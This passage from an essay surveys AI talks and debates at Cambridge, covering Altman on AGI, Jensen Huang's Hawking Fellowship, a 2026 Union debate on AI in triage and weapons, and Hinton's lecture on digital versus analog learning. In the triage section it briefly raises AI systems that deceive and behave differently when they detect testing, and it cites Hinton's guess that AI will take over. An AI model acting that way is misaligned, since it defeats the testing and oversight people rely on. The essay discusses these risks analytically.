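The students asked about open source, safety, machine awareness and the path to AGI. One asked about the AI researcher Andrew Ng's recent interview on AI regulation. Altman replied that open source was good and important, but that he respectfully disagreed with releasing every model immediately, without proper testing. LeCun had argued the opposite in Toronto, saying that AI should be as open as Wikipedia, while Tegmark had warned that murderers would have access to open models too. Altman's caution was reasonable, though OpenAI also had a commercial interest in keeping its best models closed.

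Altman's answer to a student who asked whether making large language models bigger would lead to AGI attracted the most attention. "I think we need another breakthrough," he said. He thought that OpenAI could and should keep climbing its "current hill", whose peak was still a long way off. He thought the missing abilities might emerge on their own if the company pushed the models extremely far, but he didn't expect that to happen within reasonable limits.

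Altman said the missing ability was discovery. A system that could not discover new physics would not be a superintelligence, he argued, and training a model to copy human behaviour and writing would probably not be enough. OpenAI's next task was to find out what to add. The student had asked about AGI, though, and Altman's test was for superintelligence, a higher standard. Most people never discover any physics, so a system could match them at a very wide range of work without doing so either.

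Critics of language models welcomed the answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that these methods can reason reliably, summarized it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". LeCun summarized it as diminishing returns from enlarging models that write by predicting one word after another. He still thought deep learning was the right foundation, but wanted different designs and training goals.

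The Decoder's headline, "Scaling large language models is not enough", was a fair summary. Marcus's translation was inaccurate because a wall blocks further progress, and Altman had said that there was a lot of hill left. LeCun was closer, although Altman didn't say that the returns were shrinking, only that they probably wouldn't include the ability he cared about most.

By late 2026 that ability looks much closer. AI systems have proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, which is far more than copying human text, though it isn't new physics. It isn't clear whether these systems contain the breakthrough Altman was waiting for or have taken the same approach further.

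## 2024 to 2026: Jensen Huang, AI in life-and-death decisions, and Geoffrey Hinton's Cambridge talks

In the term after Altman's lecture, the Union planned two events that touched on AI, both about politics rather than extinction. The Cambridge Union's *Lent Term 2024* (2024) advertises a panel on 13 February about technology that targets minority groups. Its subjects were bias in AI systems and China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-west of the country. The panellists included Arshin Adib-Moghaddam, who had written a book on whether AI is racist, and the Uyghur poet Aziz Isa Elkun, who had made a short film about his experiences after China blocked phone calls between Uyghurs at home and abroad.

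The motion for 7 March was "This House Believes Modern Technology Will Destroy Liberal Democracy". The organisers asked how eighteenth-century institutions could withstand "the power of AI" and tyrants who can influence the news with a click. They also suggested a counterargument, that the internet has spread knowledge and made the powerful more accountable. Most of the six listed guests worked on technology policy. No result has been found.

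Hawking had voiced a similar fear in 2016, when he said that AI might give a few people new ways to oppress the many. Whether such misuse of AI is an existential threat depends on how long its effects last. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would permanently ruin humanity's future, but an election swung by fake videos would not.

After that, AI seems to have dropped off the programme for a while. The Cambridge Union's *Easter Term 2024* (2024) lists six main debates, on subjects from the House of Lords to masculinity, but none on AI. The president's introduction to its *Michaelmas Term 2024* (2024) mentions debates on vaccination and the privatisation of the health service, and the introduction to its *Lent Term 2025* (2025) mentions veganism and fascism in America. These introductions cover only the highlights, so they may omit a debate on AI, but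 no AI motion has turned up between March 2024 and February 2026.

### Jensen Huang's lecture

Huang received the Hawking Fellowship at the Union on 4 November 2025. He founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it since. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for video games that turned out to suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once.

The fullest account of the evening is by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who attended and asked Huang a question. *Jensen Huang receives the Hawking Fellowship at Cambridge* (Madhavapeddy, 2025) does not mention the dangers of AI. It contains one listener's notes on what he found memorable, so it may omit remarks that are in the recording, but risk was probably not a main theme.

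Huang was excited about what AI could do for medicine. He found it odd that people have to "discover" drugs. Physical laws govern how molecules in the body interact, so in principle researchers could design a drug much as engineers design a bridge, but in practice the interactions are too complicated. Huang's solution was to train AI models of biology, and he wanted to be able to question a protein in conversation, for example about how it would bind to another molecule.

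A model that predicts how a molecule will act on the body could help someone design a poison as well as a medicine. Tegmark had warned in Toronto about people using an obedient AI to kill. An opponent in a Thursday debate would probably have raised this risk, but Huang faced only questions from the audience, and the one Madhavapeddy reports was about exams.

Huang also said that he didn't really like competing, and that "Nvidia is a company that succeeds when other companies succeed". This describes Nvidia's place in the AI industry well, since rival developers buy its chips and it earns money whichever of them is ahead. Tegmark worried that competition would push companies and armies to hand control to machines. Even if Huang doesn't really like competing, selling chips to many of the competitors does nothing to slow that down.

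Madhavapeddy admired the company's patience in betting on new hardware through six generations of computing, sometimes at a real cost. In 2001 he bought one of its graphics cards, which had expensive circuits that no software could yet use. Programmers later found ways to run general calculations on such circuits, which made modern machine learning practical.

His own question was whether AI had finally made it pointless to rank brilliant students by examination. Huang began by saying that Nvidia doesn't fire its lowest-ranked employees. Some of them have done badly only because they took a risk, he said, and they may come up with the fresh ideas in the next cycle. He then argued that an exam hides information and makes students recall it. Google had made people wonder in the early 2000s what libraries were for, he said, and AI now makes specialist knowledge so easy to find that testing recall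 tells an examiner less. He thought universities could focus on qualities that stay useful, such as the courage to take risks and the honesty to admit that a plan needs to change.

This argument is weaker against exams that test reasoning as well as memory, such as a mathematics paper that asks for a proof. People also need to know a subject fairly well to notice when an AI's answer is wrong. Madhavapeddy doesn't expect Cambridge to abolish exams soon, but wouldn't be surprised if their format changed dramatically by the end of the decade.

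Much of the press coverage was about Huang's character. Business Chief's *Jensen Huang* says that his mother taught him English from a dictionary although she didn't speak it, and that he approaches almost everything by asking how hard it can be. NVIDIA published his tribute to Hawking, in which he said Hawking had taught people that "discovery is an act of optimism", though Hawking had been less confident about AI.

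The warning about AI in the coverage came from King Charles. Business Chief's *Why Did King Charles Warn Nvidia's CEO on the Risks of AI?* covers the fellowship, the King's warning to Huang, and another award, the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

No announcement of a Hawking fellow for 2026 has turned up.

### Should AI make decisions about human life?

The student newspaper Varsity previewed the Lent 2026 programme in *Mohammad Stayyeh, Kunal Shah, and Don McLean to speak at the Union* (2026), reporting twelve debates, some of them on technology. The debate on Thursday 19 February had the motion "THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About Human Life" (THB stands for "This House Believes"). No report of the speeches or the vote has been found. The best evidence of the organisers' intentions is the Cambridge Union's announcement, *THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About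 Human Life*.

The organisers wrote that algorithms were moving from sharing information to "medical triage and autonomous defence". Triage means deciding which patients to treat first when there isn't enough time or equipment for everyone. They asked whether a machine could bring "objective precision" to such decisions, or whether people must never hand over the power to make them.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who works on AI consciousness and ethics, was due to speak for the motion with two students. All three speakers against it were guests. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, has worked with the AI company Anthropic on deception in language models. Allison Gardner is a Labour MP with a background in health technology and algorithmic bias, and Demetrius Floudas is a lawyer who specialises in AI governance. If this line-up held, the opposition had three specialists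 and the proposition had one, so a win for the noes would be a little less impressive.

The simplest argument for the motion is that a more accurate system saves more lives. Suppose doctors in an emergency department see 1,000 patients and wrongly send 40 urgent cases to the back of the queue, while a computer program would do this to only 25. With the program, fifteen fewer people would face a dangerous delay, and it seems cruel to refuse them that for the sake of a principle.

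But a program that makes fewer errors overall can still be worse for one group. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority, that the doctors' errors are spread evenly across all patients, and that 20 of the program's 25 errors fall on the minority because its training data included too few people like them. The doctors would misjudge four of these patients and the program would misjudge 20, five times as many. A hospital could find and fix this if it checked the results for each group separately, so the example supports careful testing more than a ban.

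Barez's research points to a harder problem, because testing assumes that a system will behave on the ward as it did in the trial, and a system capable of deception might not. This matters little for a simple program that scores blood pressure and pulse, but much more for a general AI agent that can work out when people are testing it.

"Objective precision" also doesn't determine what the system should aim for. A hospital with one intensive care bed might have to choose between an 80-year-old with a 70% chance of surviving in it and a 30-year-old with a 50% chance. A program designed to save the most lives would give the bed to the older patient, and one designed to save the most years of life would give it to the younger. Better predictions can't settle which rule is right. The Union had scheduled a debate on roughly this question for 1 February 2024, on the motion "You Can Put a Number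 on Human Life". Someone has to choose that number before a machine can use it, so a decision that looks objective still contains a person's moral judgement, which the patient may never hear about.

Using a program also makes it harder to settle who is responsible. Patients can ask a doctor for reasons, and complain or sue if the reasons are bad. With a program, the hospital, the developer and the doctor who followed its advice can all blame one another. Lawmakers could deal with much of this by deciding in advance who pays. But compensation would not satisfy someone who thinks a dying patient is owed a decision by another person, which the organisers' word "never" seems to imply.

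These arguments weigh differently for autonomous weapons, because a weapon may be used to choose whom to kill, whereas everyone involved in triage wants the patients to live. The best case for allowing autonomous weapons is probably defence against incoming missiles, which have nobody on board and can arrive too fast for a person to react. The case is much weaker for a machine that targets people, since it may not recognise an attempt to surrender and won't refuse an unlawful order on grounds of conscience. A member of the audience could reasonably support AI in triage and oppose it in weapons, but the motion put both to a single vote. It also didn't specify whether a person could overrule the machine.

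This motion was about whether to allow AI in life-and-death decisions, whereas the 2023 motion was a prediction about what AI might do to humanity. People can take a position on this one without any view on superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy might still refuse to let a program allocate hospital beds. A narrow medical tool that couldn't threaten anyone outside the hospital might be welcome even to people who fear extinction.

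The two questions are connected because many small permissions for machines to decide might add up to the voluntary surrender of control that Tegmark described. Each step might look like the triage case, in which a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A rule that a person must always be able to take a decision back would prevent this and keep most of the medical benefits, but it would help little against a missile that arrives in seconds.

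### Geoffrey Hinton in Cambridge

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, is one of the best-known people to have warned about it. No Union recording of him has turned up, and he isn't among the Hawking fellows. His documented Cambridge talks had other hosts.

Geoffrey Hinton gave a public lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", on 25 May 2023, soon after announcing that he was leaving Google and citing concerns about AI's risks. The hosts were the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the university's Department of Engineering, according to the Leverhulme Centre's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) confirms that the lecture took place. The Leverhulme Centre's *Two Paths to Intelligence lecture available online*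 later announced that the hosts had put the recording online.

The next evening Hinton gave an interview in the Keynes Lecture Theatre at King's College, where he had started as a student in 1967. The theatre is easy to confuse with the Union's Keynes Library. King's E-Lab's *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI* (2023) includes a recording of the interview. King's appears to have hosted him again on 16 October 2025.

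The two paths in the lecture's title are two ways of building a machine that learns. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so the same program runs identically on any number of machines, but this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. The alternative is analog hardware, which needs far less power and makes use of the quirks of its own components. Hinton calls such a machine "mortal" because what it learns works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. It can pass on its knowledge only through a slow process in which a newer machine learns to imitate its outputs, as a pupil imitates a teacher.

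Digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training changes the weights a little at a time. If identical copies train on different data, averaging their changes lets every copy benefit from data it has never seen.

A tiny network might have two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. One copy trains on medical texts, which would raise the first weight by 0.08 and leave the second unchanged. Another trains on legal texts, which would leave the first unchanged and lower the second by 0.04. Applying the average change, +0.04 and −0.02, to both copies gives them weights of 0.54 and 0.18. Each copy's weights now reflect both sets of texts, though it processed only half the material. In the simplest kind of training, a single copy trained on both sets together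 would have taken the same step. A thousand copies could cover a thousand times as much material as one copy in the same time.

People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, and a change to one connection in a teacher's brain has no exact counterpart in a student's, so they have to use language. Copies of a network with a billion 16-bit weights would share 16 billion bits each time they averaged their changes. At Lawrence's 2019 estimate of 2,000 bits a minute, a person would have to talk non-stop for about 15 years to convey that many. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since most of those bits carry very little knowledge, but the gap is still very large.

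Hinton also thought that backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to change each weight, scales better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

One serious objection is that humanity has its own ways of pooling knowledge. A physics student can learn in a term what took Newton decades, without copying the connections in Newton's brain. The fair comparison is therefore between a group of digital copies and a whole civilisation with books and universities. Averaging also helps only when the copies learn from different, useful material, since a thousand copies that read the same page learn no more than one.

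This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Every new doctor still needs years of training, while a new copy of a trained network is ready as soon as the file is copied. The copies also need not run out of data to learn from, because systems that run experiments or write and test software produce new data as they work. Hinton's argument about the speed of learning therefore still holds fairly well despite the objection.

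Hinton's argument about averaging weights doesn't establish what such machines would do with their intelligence. In October 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he told an audience there, "My guess is that they will take over", and added that he hoped he was wrong. To get from fast learning to a takeover, he needs a further argument that people will fail to control the machines' goals. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks engineers can keep that control, and the argument about averaging weights doesn't show that he is wrong.
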